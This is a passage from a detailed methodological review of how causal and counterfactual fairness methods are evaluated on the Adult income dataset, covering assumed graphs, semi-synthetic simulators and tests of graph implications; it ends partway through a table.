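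The scoring requires a graph. Robertson and colleagues fitted the equations for their graph with DoWhy, an open-source causal inference library that tests several kinds of predictive model for each variable and keeps the best.

The average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01, and its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary predictor. This good result depends on very little of the graph. When the protected attribute has no causes in a graph, its average effect on the predictions equals the difference between the groups' average predictions, as long as the fitted equations reproduce the data. In the invented example, the predictor that uses only X outputs 0.332 on average for people with A = 1 and 0.268 for people with A = 0, and the difference is the same 0.064 that came from changing A. An average effect near zero therefore means that FairPFN gives both racial groups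 about the same average prediction, which anyone could check without fitting a causal model.

The graph matters much more for individuals, for whom the paper gives two different figures. According to the main text, changing a person's race always changed FairPFN's prediction by less than 0.2. An appendix caption gives a mean change of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.75, which would move at least one person's predicted chance of a high income by 75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 85%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The text describes a chart of the distribution of errors, so the 0.2 may leave out extreme cases, or the two figures may come from different runs. For the law students, the text and the appendix both give about 0.05.

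Robertson and colleagues also compared each method with a reference they call Cntf. Avg., which runs an ordinary predictor on a person's real record and on the counterfactual one, then averages the two outputs. The person and their counterfactual version get the same average, so the reference is perfectly fair under the fitted equations. FairPFN's predictions on Adult differed from the reference by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

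A much simpler baseline, Unaware, has exactly the same figures. The name usually refers to a predictor trained without the protected attribute, but this paper uses it for one trained with that attribute. Unaware makes a prediction for each value of race, leaving the record's other columns unchanged, and averages the results. This method does not account for any effect of race through education, occupation or marriage, yet its predictions are as close to the reference on average as FairPFN's. FairPFN has somewhat fewer outliers, 0.60% of predictions against 1.49% for Unaware.

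Distance from this reference is a poor measure of fairness, so the tie does not show that FairPFN is only as fair as Unaware. Another baseline, CFP, predicts from the noise terms that DoWhy inferred from the assumed graph. Race does not influence those terms in the fitted model, so CFP should be counterfactually fair there. Yet its difference from the reference is 0.05 ± 0.06, the same as that of the ordinary, uncorrected predictor. A predictor that gives everyone the same output is also perfectly fair, but it is further from the reference than both of these. The differences are also signed, so errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean. EGR, which equalizes outcomes between groups, has a mean difference of only 0.01 but a standard deviation of 0.35.

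The size of the change in each person's own prediction is a better measure. Robertson and colleagues report that FairPFN has the lowest median and maximum change of the methods without causal information, including Unaware. This is the best evidence for FairPFN in the Adult test, but the paper reports the maximum inconsistently.

FairPFN also shares an assumption with the scoring graph, even though it has no access to the graph. The protected attribute has no causes in any of FairPFN's artificial training data, and race has no causes in the graph for Adult. When Robertson and colleagues broke this assumption in simulated data, FairPFN went back to behaving like an ordinary predictor. If race does share a cause with another variable, the scoring graph is wrong and FairPFN is operating outside its training conditions, but the test on Adult can't reveal either problem.

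### C-IFair and its "Oracle"

Chikahara's C-IFair method infers a graph over groups of variables from the data. Several such graphs usually fit the data, and each may require adjusting for different variables. C-IFair estimates how unfair the predictions are under each possible adjustment and trains the predictor to reduce the highest estimate.

The test on Adult treats sex and race together as protected attributes and checks interventional fairness, which requires the predictions to have the same distribution whichever sex and race an intervention gives to everyone. Interventional fairness compares whole populations rather than each person with their own counterfactual, so it can be scored without the noise terms. Chikahara uses Zhang, Wu and Wu's graph to identify which variables to adjust for, reweights the people to make that adjustment, and measures the distance between the distributions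 of the groups' predictions, which is zero when they are identical.

The table gives means and standard deviations over 20 runs. AUC, the measure of accuracy, is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | What it does | AUC | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Uses all variables | 0.874 ± 0.004 | 0.030 ± 0.024 |
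| Unaware | Leaves out sex and race | 0.805 ± 0.049 | 0.018 ± 0.014 |
| ε-IFair | Penalizes unfairness under an inferred graph of single variables | 0.812 ± 0.006 | 0.015 ± 0.012 |
| ℓ-IFair | Does the same with a local search for adjustments | 0.764 ± 0.002 | 0.015 ± 0.008 |
| C-IFair | Penalizes unfairness under an inferred graph of groups | 0.829 ± 0.021 | 0.014 ± 0.010 |
| Oracle | Uses only variables not downstream of sex or race in the scoring graph | 0.709 ± 0.009 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

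C-IFair has the lowest unfairness apart from Oracle, but its lead of 0.001 over ε-IFair and ℓ-IFair is much smaller than the variation between runs. Its accuracy advantage over them is clearer. These results suggest that C-IFair matches the other two on fairness, as measured through this graph, and predicts income better.

The name Oracle fits Chikahara's simulations, where the true graph is available and shows which variables the protected attributes affect. On Adult, the baseline gets that information from Zhang, Wu and Wu's graph, which also supplies the adjustments for the score. Its unfairness of 0.000 follows from how it works. If the PC algorithm wrongly deleted an arrow, a variable that sex influences could end up outside the descendants of sex. Oracle would then use that variable and pass some of the effect of sex into its predictions. The score would not include this effect, because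 it is computed from the same graph.

Oracle is still useful as a check, because a score well above zero would mean something was wrong with the weights or the code. It also shows that complete fairness under this graph lowers AUC from 0.874 to 0.709.

### Agreement with the assumption

*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) states that counterfactual samples from an assumed model are hard to trust because the data do not determine the model. This basic objection applies to all these tests, and how much it weakens them depends on whether the tested method had access to the graph used for scoring.

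Oracle had access to the assumed graph, as did Zhang, Wu and Wu's repair algorithm, Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model, and the CFP baseline in the FairPFN paper. A good score for such a method mainly shows that it works as designed under that graph. Zuo and colleagues found that their method reached 100% counterfactual fairness in a simulation where it had the true causal model, as their theory predicts. That is a sound check of the method. On Adult, the method would score just as well whether the graph was true or false, as long as the scorer used the same graph.

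The harm from using a false causal graph can be measured only if the scorer has a better one. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma et al., 2023), which introduced the CLAIRE method, reports an experiment on artificial data for which the true causal model is known. One standard method had an average discrepancy between its predictions for different counterfactual groups of 8.4 when given the true model and 10.3, about 23% higher, when given a false one. This increase could have gone unnoticed if the scorer had used the same false model, and no one has the true model for Adult.

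Methods that don't use the assumed graph are at a disadvantage in such a test. Zhang, Wu and Wu compared their repair with three older methods, none of which was designed to remove the effect along paths through marital status in their graph. The effect along those paths was about 0.04 for classifiers trained on data repaired with their method, and 0.19 and 0.27 for two of the older methods. If the graph is right, those two methods leave a lot of indirect discrimination in place, but otherwise the higher figures only reflect that the methods were designed for a different goal.

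FairPFN and C-IFair did not have the scorer's graph and could have scored badly, so their good scores are more informative. But a method and the graph can agree either because both are right or because both make the same mistake. C-IFair infers its graph from the Adult records with independence tests and assumes that there are no hidden common causes. The PC algorithm produced the scoring graph from the same records, also with independence tests and the same assumption. If parents' wealth, which Adult does not record, is linked to both race and education, it will cause similar errors in both graphs.

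*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* tries to avoid assumed counterfactuals. It scores methods by whether they treat pairs of similar people alike, so both records in a pair can be real. But sex may have influenced the occupation, hours and education that make two people count as similar. In the invented example, the predictor that uses only X always gives the same output to two people with the same job, so it gets a perfect score on similar pairs, even though the true effect of A on its output is 0.064 if A causes X.

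### Is a shared graph still a useful yardstick?

One can defend these tests even if the graph is dubious. Every method gets the same task, so the tests should allow a fair comparison and expose methods that don't work as intended.

The claim about faulty methods holds up fairly well. The third older method that Zhang, Wu and Wu tested changes the training data so that the protected attribute is harder to infer from the other columns. They tuned it until the effect through marital status in the training data was 0.050. When they trained classifiers on those data and applied them to new people, the effect in the predictions was about 0.167, probably because the new people's records had not gone through the same changes. That is a weakness of the method, and it would still be a weakness under many other graphs. But simulated data can expose such faults too, and the researcher knows the right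 answer for simulated data.

Comparing methods is harder, because a shared graph ranks them correctly only if the ranking does not depend on the disputed arrows. For the two invented predictors, it does. If A causes X, A has an average effect of 0.064 on the predictor that uses only X and no effect on the one with the subtraction. If A and X share a cause, A has no effect on the predictor that uses only X, and the subtraction lowers the prediction by 0.064 for everyone who changes from A = 0 to A = 1. The ranking reverses, and giving both methods the same task doesn't help to choose between the graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this by repeating the evaluation over many graphs.

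The tests on Adult don't use the same measure. Robertson and colleagues measure changes in predicted probability for race, and Chikahara measures a distance between distributions for sex and race together. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, use three values for race and generate counterfactuals with a variational autoencoder, which rebuilds each person's record with a chosen race. They call these counterfactuals "groundtruth", although the autoencoder learned them from records in which each person has only one race. Their fairness scores on Adult range from 3.9 for their own method to 78.4 for a predictor that uses every variable, leaving out a constant prediction, which scores zero. Chikahara's scores range from 0.000 to 0.030, and there is no way to convert one scale into the other.

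Even the ranking of methods can differ between papers. Tian and colleagues report a discrepancy of 5.1 for CLAIRE, far better than the 21.7 for a predictor that leaves out race. Robertson and colleagues tested a pretrained version of CLAIRE on Adult, also for race, and found little improvement over EGR, whose predictions changed about as much between the real and counterfactual records as random predictions did. The results could differ because of the version of CLAIRE, the choice of variables or the source of the counterfactuals. Without true counterfactuals, it is hard to tell which paper's assessment of CLAIRE is more accurate.

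*Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) offers a more modest defence, that a predictor should be fair under any reasonable causal model if the true one is unknown. An analyst can therefore pick a few reasonable models, and a failure under any of them shows that the predictor isn't fair in general. A pass is much less informative, which seems right. The argument then depends on which models are reasonable. A failure doesn't matter, for example, if it occurs only because the graph lets sex influence native country.

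The standard is also very demanding. Suppose that both graphs for the invented table are reasonable and that no one's prediction may change under either. The predictor may not use A under the graph where A and X share a cause, and it may not use X either under the graph where A causes X, so it must give everyone the same output.

Adult has more variables, so the situation there is less extreme, but even under a single model, Fair-K and CLAIRE are only slightly more accurate than a constant prediction. In the test by Tian and colleagues, the constant prediction is right 72.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for Fair-K, which is built on Kusner and colleagues' method, and 73.7% for CLAIRE.

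## Testing methods on data simulated from an assumed graph

When researchers score a method on the real Adult records, they get the counterfactuals from an assumed graph, and nobody can tell whether those counterfactuals are right. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating all the records from a graph. Such data are called semi-synthetic if the model behind them is partly based on a real dataset. The graph is correct for the simulated people because it generated their records, so researchers can compute the effect of sex or race among them as precisely as they want. But they still don't know the effect among the people in the 1994 survey.

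### Effects that are true by construction

The invented model used earlier can serve as a small simulator. A test would go like this:

1. Choose the graph. Here it has arrows from A to X, from X to Y and from A to Y.
2. Write the equations, as in the invented model, or fit them to real data.
3. Sample records. Draw random noise terms for 50,000 people and compute A, X and Y for each of them.
4. Intervene in the simulator. Keep everyone's noise terms, set A to 1 for everyone and recompute X and Y, then do the same with A set to 0. The difference between the two averages of Y is the true total effect. With 50,000 people, it will usually be within 0.003 of the exact value, 0.16.
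5. Give the method only the records from step 3.
6. Compare the method's estimate with the true effect.

Suppose the method adjusts for X and returns a total effect of 0.10. This estimate is wrong by 0.06 in the simulation, but it could be right for real records, because a graph in which A and X share a cause can produce the same table. Step 4 also gives each simulated person's counterfactual outcome, which no real dataset contains.

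Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, test whether stories that language models write about people reproduce the direct, indirect and spurious effects of sex or race in a reference population. For three real US surveys, they have to estimate those effects from the data under an assumed graph. The fourth population, Census-Synth, is simulated, so they compute the effects of sex on employment and salary from the model that generates it.

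The semi-synthetic tests based on Adult keep very different amounts of the real data. Zanna and Sano keep the column names and write the equations by hand, while Johansson fits many of the equations to the records. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) keeps the records and adds an invented trait.

### Recovering a graph written by hand

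Zanna and Sano's benchmark, from their March 2026 AAAI conference paper, tests whether causal discovery algorithms can find the paths through which sex and race affect income. Its graph has 28 arrows and 15 variables named after Adult's columns. To simulate structural unfairness, the researchers drew two of the arrows directly from sex and race to income.

The simulated population matches Adult in some features, such as the 67% share of men, but not in others. Only 75% of the simulated people are White, compared with about 86% in Adult, and their ages are spread evenly between 18 and 70. The equations are hand-written rules, so the data are closer to fully synthetic than the label "semi-synthetic" suggests.

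Zanna and Sano then made the data harder to analyze. They added random noise to each continuous variable, with a standard deviation 10% of the variable's own. They replaced 5% of the entries in each categorical column with a wrong category. They also included a hidden common cause, meant to represent social privilege, that influences years of education, capital gains, weekly hours and income. They generated four datasets from the same graph with different random seeds.

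They compared seven algorithms. PC uses independence tests, and GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score for how well the graph fits the data. NOTEARS and DAGMA turn the search into a numerical optimization problem. The other three ask a language model, GPT-4, whether one variable causes another. LLM Pairwise asks about pairs of variables using their names and descriptions, and LLM BFS starts from variables with no causes and works outward. Zanna and Sano's method also uses statistical associations in the data to decide which pairs to ask about.

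In the table, precision is the share of an algorithm's arrows that are in the true graph, and recall is the share of the true arrows it finds. F1 combines the two and is 1 for a perfect result. The last two columns count paths from sex, race and age to income. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Algorithm | Arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 | Direct paths | Indirect paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
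| True graph | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| PC | 33 | 0.352 | 0.420 | 0.382 | 0 | 1 ± 1 |
| GES | 44 | 0.368 | 0.580 | 0.473 | 0 | 45 ± 10 |
| NOTEARS | 27 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |
| DAGMA | 50 | 0.141 | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM Pairwise | 69 | 0.331 | 0.813 | 0.470 | 3 | 222 ± 99 |
| LLM BFS | 64 | 0.332 | 0.750 | 0.456 | 3 | 44 ± 18 |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 0.792 | 0.464 | 0.585 | 2 | 3 ± 1 |

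Zanna and Sano's method draws few arrows, and most of them are right. It is the only one to find the direct arrows from sex and race without adding a false one from age. But it finds only about 3 indirect paths, while the graph has 25, so someone using it for a fairness audit would miss most of the ways sex and race affect income in this graph. LLM Pairwise connects about two thirds of all possible pairs of variables, so it has high recall but also produces hundreds of paths that don't exist.

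A method can score well on a summary measure despite such errors. Zanna and Sano divide their estimate of the total effect of the sensitive attributes by the variance of income, which gives 28.5 for the true graph. LLM BFS comes closest, at 20.7, although its graph contains a false direct path and far too many indirect ones. Zanna and Sano's own method gets 4.6. In the conference version of their paper, they warn that poor methods can look good on this measure and recommend looking at individual paths.

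The total effect behind that measure is also hard to interpret. It is 4.89 for the true graph, but income is either 0 or 1, so changing everyone's sex cannot change average income by more than 1. The number may be a sum of coefficients along paths.

We can calculate the ordinary total effect of sex from the published rules if we assume that the code 0 means male and White, as the order of the categories suggests. Before the wrong labels are added, a simulated person has a high income only if he is a White man and passes thresholds for capital gains, years of education and weekly hours. About 30% of people would have a high income if everyone were a man, and none would if everyone were a woman, so the total effect is about 0.3.

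The direct effect depends on whether sex is changed in the income rule for women or for men. If the rule were applied to women as if they were men, but they kept their own occupations and capital gains, almost none would pass the capital gains threshold, so the direct effect is close to zero despite the arrow from sex to income. If the rule were applied to men as if they were women, and nothing else about them changed, all the men with high incomes would lose them, and the direct effect would be as large as the total effect. Calling an effect "true by construction" therefore doesn't specify which of these quantities a method should recover.

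### Problems with the answer key

The published rules also don't match the graph that Zanna and Sano use to score the algorithms. Twelve arrows in the graph point to income, but the rule for income uses only five of those variables: sex, race, capital gains, years of education and weekly hours. The other seven arrows, including one from the survey weight, correspond to no effect in the data. An algorithm that learned everything it could from the data would still miss these seven, so its recall would be 21/28, or 0.75.

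LLM Pairwise has a recall of 0.813, so it must have received credit for some arrows that the rules don't use. GPT-4 can predict from the variable names alone that occupation affects income. Fifteen of the 25 indirect paths in the answer key also end in one of the unused arrows. The scores therefore favor algorithms that draw on common beliefs about income over algorithms that use only the data.

The rules put PC at a further disadvantage. Sex, race and native country determine a simulated person's education, and education and sex determine occupation. People with the same sex, race and native country therefore have the same education and occupation, apart from the wrong labels added later. PC deletes the arrow between two variables if they are unrelated among people who match on other variables, so it can delete the correct arrow from education to occupation. Real people of the same sex,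 race and native country have many different jobs, so PC's low score here is weak evidence about how it would do on the real records.

GPT-4 may have seen Adult and published graphs for it during training, which makes its results harder to interpret. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Li and Russo, 2026) proposes a way of testing language models that reduces this memorization problem and includes new random graphs with meaningful variable names. General knowledge can also lower a language model's score. LLM Pairwise and LLM BFS lose points for an arrow from age to income that appears in Nabi and Shpitser's graph for Adult. The arrow may be correct for the real people in Adult even if it is wrong for the simulated ones.

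The method's score also benefits from tuning. Zanna and Sano ran 200 trials of their method on each dataset to find the settings with the highest F1, which measures agreement with the true graph, and reported the best result. The true graph therefore influenced the choice of settings, even though the algorithm never received it directly. They chose among five settings each for NOTEARS and DAGMA in a similar way. This tuning isn't possible on the real Adult records, whose true graph is unknown, so 0.585 is probably higher than the method would score without access to the true graph.

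### Seven years of simulated income

Adult describes each person once, but it can take years for a decision to affect someone's income. Johansson's simulator, IncomeSCM, uses Adult to generate a sequence of yearly records. It first generates a population that resembles Adult, using equations that Johansson fitted to 30,162 complete records based on the graph described earlier. For example, the simulator draws each person's level of education at random, with probabilities that a logistic regression calculates from age, race, sex and native country.

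Adult records only whether income is above $50,000, so Johansson had to invent dollar amounts. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted how likely each person was to earn more than that. Johansson then rescaled these probabilities so their average matched the average US salary. A simulated income therefore mostly reflects how closely a person resembles the high earners in Adult.

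Johansson designed the rules for year-to-year changes by hand, because Adult has no second year of data to learn them from. Age goes up by one, and sex and race stay the same. People keep their household role with a fixed probability, and otherwise the simulator draws a new one from the starting equation. Johansson also added a variable for whether someone studies full-time, takes a day or evening course, or doesn't study that year. Studying can raise a person's education, which affects later income.

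The simulated population resembles Adult in most respects, but 42.3% of people have incomes above $50,000, compared with 24.9% in Adult, mainly because of the new income scale, and 13.5% are wives, compared with 4.7%. The equation for weekly hours explains only 28% of the variation in hours, and the rest is random noise.

Johansson's test concerns how much a year of full-time study in year 2, compared with no study, changes income in year 7. Johansson did not test the effects of sex or race because no experimenter could change either. The simulator could still be used to compute their effects, since it has an equation for everything downstream of them.

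To find the true effect, Johansson simulated the same people twice, once with everyone studying in year 2 and once with nobody studying, and let them choose freely afterward. The average difference in income was $40,919. That is more than half the average simulated income, but it depends heavily on the hand-designed rules and is not an estimate of what a year of study is worth.

The estimators ran on a separate set of 50,000 simulated records, in which people chose for themselves whether to study. The table shows how far some of their estimates were from the true average effect. The estimators adjusted either for all variables recorded before the decision or only for the direct causes of studying. Both choices are valid under the simulator's graph.

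| Estimator | Error with all variables | Error with direct causes only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for those who study and those who don't, boosted trees | $207 | $16,549 |
| Same, random forests | $2,719 | $10,931 |
| One model with study as an input, ridge regression | $400 | $1,701 |
| Same, random forest | $487 | $1,143 |
| Matching each person with a similar one | $7,147 | $8,937 |
| Weighting, logistic regression | $18,645 | $12,106 |
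| Weighting, random forest | $57,025 | $58,118 |

The boosted trees have the smallest error in one column and an error of 40% of the true effect in the other. The graph and the choice of variables are correct in both cases, and the errors come from estimating the effect with a limited number of records. Even a correct graph for Adult would therefore not guarantee an accurate estimate.

Weighting with a random forest has an error larger than the effect it estimates. This method gives more weight to people whose decision to study, or not to study, was unlikely given their other characteristics. In IncomeSCM the decision is very predictable, so a few people with surprising choices can get enormous weights. The models predict who studies with an AUC of 0.98, and this accuracy makes the problem worse because it means few similar people made different choices.

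Estimating how the effect varies between people is harder still. Johansson scored these estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a method that gives everyone the true average effect. The best method, separate random forests, reached 0.30. A single random forest with study as an input predicted the recorded incomes just as well but reached only 0.03. When Johansson asked only how the effect varies with education, the separate random forests fell to −0.61, the worst of the five methods shown, while the best reached 0.33. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts recorded incomes on real data, but in this test that was a poor guide to how well it estimated effects.

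This test has no hidden common causes, since the data include every direct cause of the decision to study. It therefore shows only what can go wrong when the assumptions hold. Johansson also points out that no simulated person drops out or dies, so a simulation of 100 years would include people well over 150 years old.

### An invented trait in the real records

Anthis and Veitch studied when a researcher can check counterfactual fairness without knowing any counterfactuals. They proposed that, depending on how a dataset became biased, counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to a criterion that uses only recorded data. To test this, they gave each record in Adult an invented protected attribute, A, set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. When A was 1, they changed the person's race to "Other" with probability 0.8. They therefore knew how A influenced the rest of the record.

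They then produced three biased versions of the data. In the version with measurement error, A affects the recorded income label but not the true one. In the other two, who is in the dataset depends on A and on either income or the other attributes. According to their theory, a counterfactually fair predictor should satisfy demographic parity under measurement error, equalized odds under selection by income, and calibration under selection by other attributes. Calibration means that among people with the same prediction, the two groups have equal shares of high incomes.

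| Bias in the data | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection by income | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by other attributes | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each case, the gap is almost zero for the criterion that the theory predicts will hold and larger for the others, which is good evidence that the theory and the code work. Checking the wrong criterion would be misleading. With measurement error, for example, a predictor that is counterfactually fair by construction has a calibration gap of 82 percentage points.

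The experiment also bears on whether fairness reduces accuracy. Under measurement error, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary predictor on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). Much of its apparent loss of accuracy came from scoring it against biased labels. With selection by other attributes, the two predictors were about equally accurate.

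Like the Unaware baseline of Robertson and colleagues, the fair predictor averages the ordinary predictions for A = 1 and A = 0, here weighted by group size. Anthis and Veitch prove that this predictor is counterfactually fair if the association between A and the label is "purely spurious", so that once A is known, nothing A influences helps to predict income.

That condition is plausible for an invented trait that changes only the race column. It is much less plausible for sex, which probably influences occupation, a predictor of income. In the invented model, where A causes X, changing everyone from A = 0 to A = 1 still raises this predictor's output by 0.06 on average. The experiment doesn't show that the averaging method would make predictions on Adult fair with respect to sex.

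### Do simulated results carry over?

None of these tests measures the effect of sex on income in the real data. In Zanna and Sano's simulation, the effect is about 0.3 because of the rules they wrote. In Anthis and Veitch's data, the protected attribute has no effect on true income. Both designs are legitimate, and a method could pass both tests, but the two designs can't both describe the people in Adult.

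Simulated data could still help researchers choose a method. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that synthetic experiments are necessary because no real dataset records counterfactual outcomes. In a simulation, researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the amount of noise or the strength of a hidden cause, and see how a method's results change. *Position* recommends starting with a simple case and adding complications one at a time. Zanna and Sano report results only for the combination of noise, wrong labels and a hidden cause, so readers can't tell which of these harmed each algorithm's results most.

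Simulations are especially useful for seeing how a method behaves when its assumptions fail. Poinsot and colleagues tested CausalNF, a neural network for estimating counterfactuals, on two causal models that generate the same records but different counterfactuals, as the invented model and its altered version do. CausalNF consistently learned one of the two models and made large errors whenever the other was true. Anyone using it on real data would get one answer, with no sign that another fit the records equally well.

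But researchers usually design these tests for their own methods, and Poinsot and colleagues warn that researchers' expectations can influence the design even when they don't intend to cheat. A simulator also leaves out whatever its designers don't know about. Fitting it to real data doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to choose the graph and the form of the equations. Poinsot and colleagues also report that when Curth and colleagues changed only the outcome equations of a popular benchmark, the ranking of the methods changed considerably.

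Randomness can affect test results as much as the design of the test does. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, a widely used program that learns to generate realistic data with a known effect. They first reproduced a published result, an error of 0.17 for a true effect of 4.02. With 20 random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. When they kept the seed fixed and used 100 versions of the original dataset, the average error rose to 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. A method that ranked first in one run could be among the worst in another.

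Zanna and Sano's results were very stable across their four seeds, but all four datasets came from the same graph and rules. The ranking was different on Child, a simulated medical network with 20 variables. NOTEARS was the worst algorithm on the Adult-based data, with an F1 of 0.039, but came second on Child with 0.356, ahead of PC and GES. Rerunning a simulation with new seeds can show whether a result was due to chance, but not whether it would hold under different equations.

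In *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018) tested directly whether a simulation fitted to a dataset identifies the best method for that dataset. They used data from a US job-training program that had assigned places at random, so they knew how well each estimator performed. They tried to predict this performance with two kinds of simulation. One generates artificial records from distributions fitted to the data. The other labels some untreated people as trained and checks whether an estimator finds the correct effect, which is zero.

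Both simulations were no better than random choice at picking the estimator with the smallest bias, and often worse. In two of the three cases, the simulated ranking was negatively correlated with the true one. In one case, the chosen estimator was on average at least 30 times as biased as the best. The simulations did better at predicting mean squared error, which also includes random variation between samples, but resampling the original data worked at least as well.

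Advani and colleagues explain that a simulation is guaranteed to pick the right estimator only if it reproduces the estimators' biases and the order of their variances. Researchers who already knew the biases would have little need for the simulation. If marital status and income share a hidden cause in Adult, a simulator that omits it would not reproduce the resulting bias, however closely its records resembled the real ones.

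*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 112 semi-simulated datasets and 5 real ones. Method rankings on the semi-simulated data did not carry over to the real data, even with the same measures of success. One real dataset, with nearly 14 million records from online advertising, has a semi-simulated version that keeps each person's characteristics and treatment. The best methods and the overall order still differed somewhat between the two.

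This evidence is limited, partly because Panagopoulos couldn't measure the true effects in the real datasets either. The comparison relies on quantities such as the benefit among the 20% of people a method would treat first, and a method can choose those people well without accurately estimating the size of the effect. The datasets also concern treatments such as marketing e-mails, which a company can assign at random.

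*Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (2026) reports a more favorable result from comparing estimators on real-data benchmarks and on simulated data. A simulator based on a language model reproduced the direction of every estimator's bias and often came close to its size. One estimator had a bias of 0.0243 on the real benchmark and 0.0202 in the simulation. A simulator based on another type of neural network did much worse. The paper recommends using such simulations to anticipate how estimators will behave, "not as independent validation of the real causal effect".

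Simulated rankings can therefore carry over to real data, but whether they do depends on the simulator. Researchers found this out by comparing the simulator with a benchmark for the real data, and Adult has no such benchmark for the effects of sex and race. Still, if a weighting method's error is larger than the effect itself when there are no hidden causes and every assumption holds, researchers have good reason to be careful with it on real records where the groups overlap as little. A method that succeeds in the same simulation could still fail on Adult because of something the simulator leaves out.

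## Testing the assumed graph against the Adult records

The Adult records can contradict an assumed graph but cannot prove it right. Each missing arrow implies that certain variables are unrelated, which researchers can check in the data. The best-known graphs for Adult fail one of the simplest checks because they treat sex as unrelated to age and race, while the men and women in the file differ in both.

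### What a missing arrow predicts

In a causal graph, any path between two variables can associate them, whichever way its arrows point. If education affects income only through occupation, the two are associated in the whole population but not among people with the same occupation. Likewise, two variables associated only through a common cause are unrelated among people who share its value. By contrast, if sex and age both influence marital status, the path through this common effect associates them among people with the same marital status but not in the whole population.

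With these rules, a researcher can turn a graph into a list of independences that must hold in the data, called its testable implications. Every implication comes from a missing arrow, because no comparison of this kind can make two variables independent if an arrow connects them directly, according to the course notes *Testing causal graphs*. The R package dagitty has a function that derives the implications and tests them on a dataset, described in dagitty's *Test Graph against Data*. If an implication fails its test, researchers can discard the model, as *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains.

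Researchers seldom run such tests. *A Simple Unified Approach to Testing High-Dimensional Conditional Independences* (Ankan and Textor, 2022) cites a review of hundreds of health papers with causal graphs and reports that none of the graphs had been tested against its dataset. According to *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024), most of those graphs had missing arrows and therefore implied testable predictions.

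### Statistical significance and effect size

A researcher can test whether two variables are unrelated among similar people by dividing the records into groups of such people, testing within each group and combining the results. This works badly when there are many groups. Adult has 41 native countries, 16 levels of education and 14 occupations, which makes 9,184 combinations with about five records each on average. With groups this small, the test tends to miss a dependence even when one exists.

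Ankan and Textor ran the PC algorithm on 1,000 Adult records with a standard conditional independence test. It connected almost none of the variables, although most pairs are substantially dependent. They write that nobody knows the true structure, but that "any reasonable structure should be dense".

Ankan and Textor's own test predicts each of the two variables from the conditioning variables and checks whether the prediction errors are associated. For an ordered variable such as education, a person's error is the estimated probability that similar people have less education minus the probability that they have more. With this test, PC connected more of Adult's variables. Ankan and Textor used the test to learn connections from the data, not to check a graph already drawn for Adult.

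Simple comparisons between large groups have the opposite problem, because they detect differences too small to matter. Adult has 32,650 men and 16,192 women. For a trait that about half of all people have, a difference of one percentage point between the sexes is statistically significant at the 5% level but would hardly change any effect computed from the graph.

The size of a dependence is therefore more informative than its p-value. For pairs of variables in Adult, Ankan and Textor measure it with

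RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (n · df))

where χ² is the usual test statistic for independence, df is its degrees of freedom and n is the number of records. They count a pair as dependent if the result is above 0.05. The one-point difference gives about 0.008, and it would take a difference of about five points to reach 0.05. That threshold is a convention. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* avoids a threshold by reporting an estimate and a 95% interval for each independence its graph implies.

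### Sex, age and race

In the graphs by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa, sex and age have no causes. Every path between them passes through a common effect, such as marital status or income, so the two should be unrelated in the records without any adjustment. Johansson also gives race and native country no causes, which implies that race is unrelated to both sex and native country. People born in the Philippines would then be as likely to be White as people born in the United States, which is plainly false.

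Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, checked the prediction about sex while testing a program that removes the effect of sex from data. Their plots showed that the women in the file were more likely than the men to be in their early twenties and more likely to be Black, although they thought the usual Adult graph made intuitive sense. They reported no formal test, but the differences are large. In the standard training set of 32,561 records, women average 36.9 years old and men 39.4, and 14% of the women are Black, compared with 7% of the men. The RMSEA for sex and being Black is about 0.115, more than twice Ankan and Textor's threshold.

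When the data contradict an independence implied by the graph, one remedy is to add an arrow between the two variables. Ankan and Textor (2025), in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, developed a method in which tests identify pairs that need an arrow and an expert chooses its direction. In their simulations, it began to outperform purely automatic methods once the expert was right in two out of three cases. For sex and age, neither direction makes sense, because getting older doesn't change a person's sex and sex doesn't affect when a person was born.

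Women live longer than men, so even a complete survey would show some association between sex and age, with women older on average. In Adult, however, the women are younger on average. Plečko and Meinshausen attribute the associations to sampling bias, meaning that they come from how people were selected for the dataset.

### How selection creates associations

An invented population shows how this can happen. It has 1,000 younger women, 1,000 younger men, 1,000 older women and 1,000 older men. None of the younger people are married, and 80% of each older group is. The file includes only people who work: 80% of the younger people, all the unmarried older people, 400 of the 800 older wives and 700 of the 800 older husbands.

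| | Population | Share married | In the file | Share married in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 1,000 | 0% | 800 | 0% |
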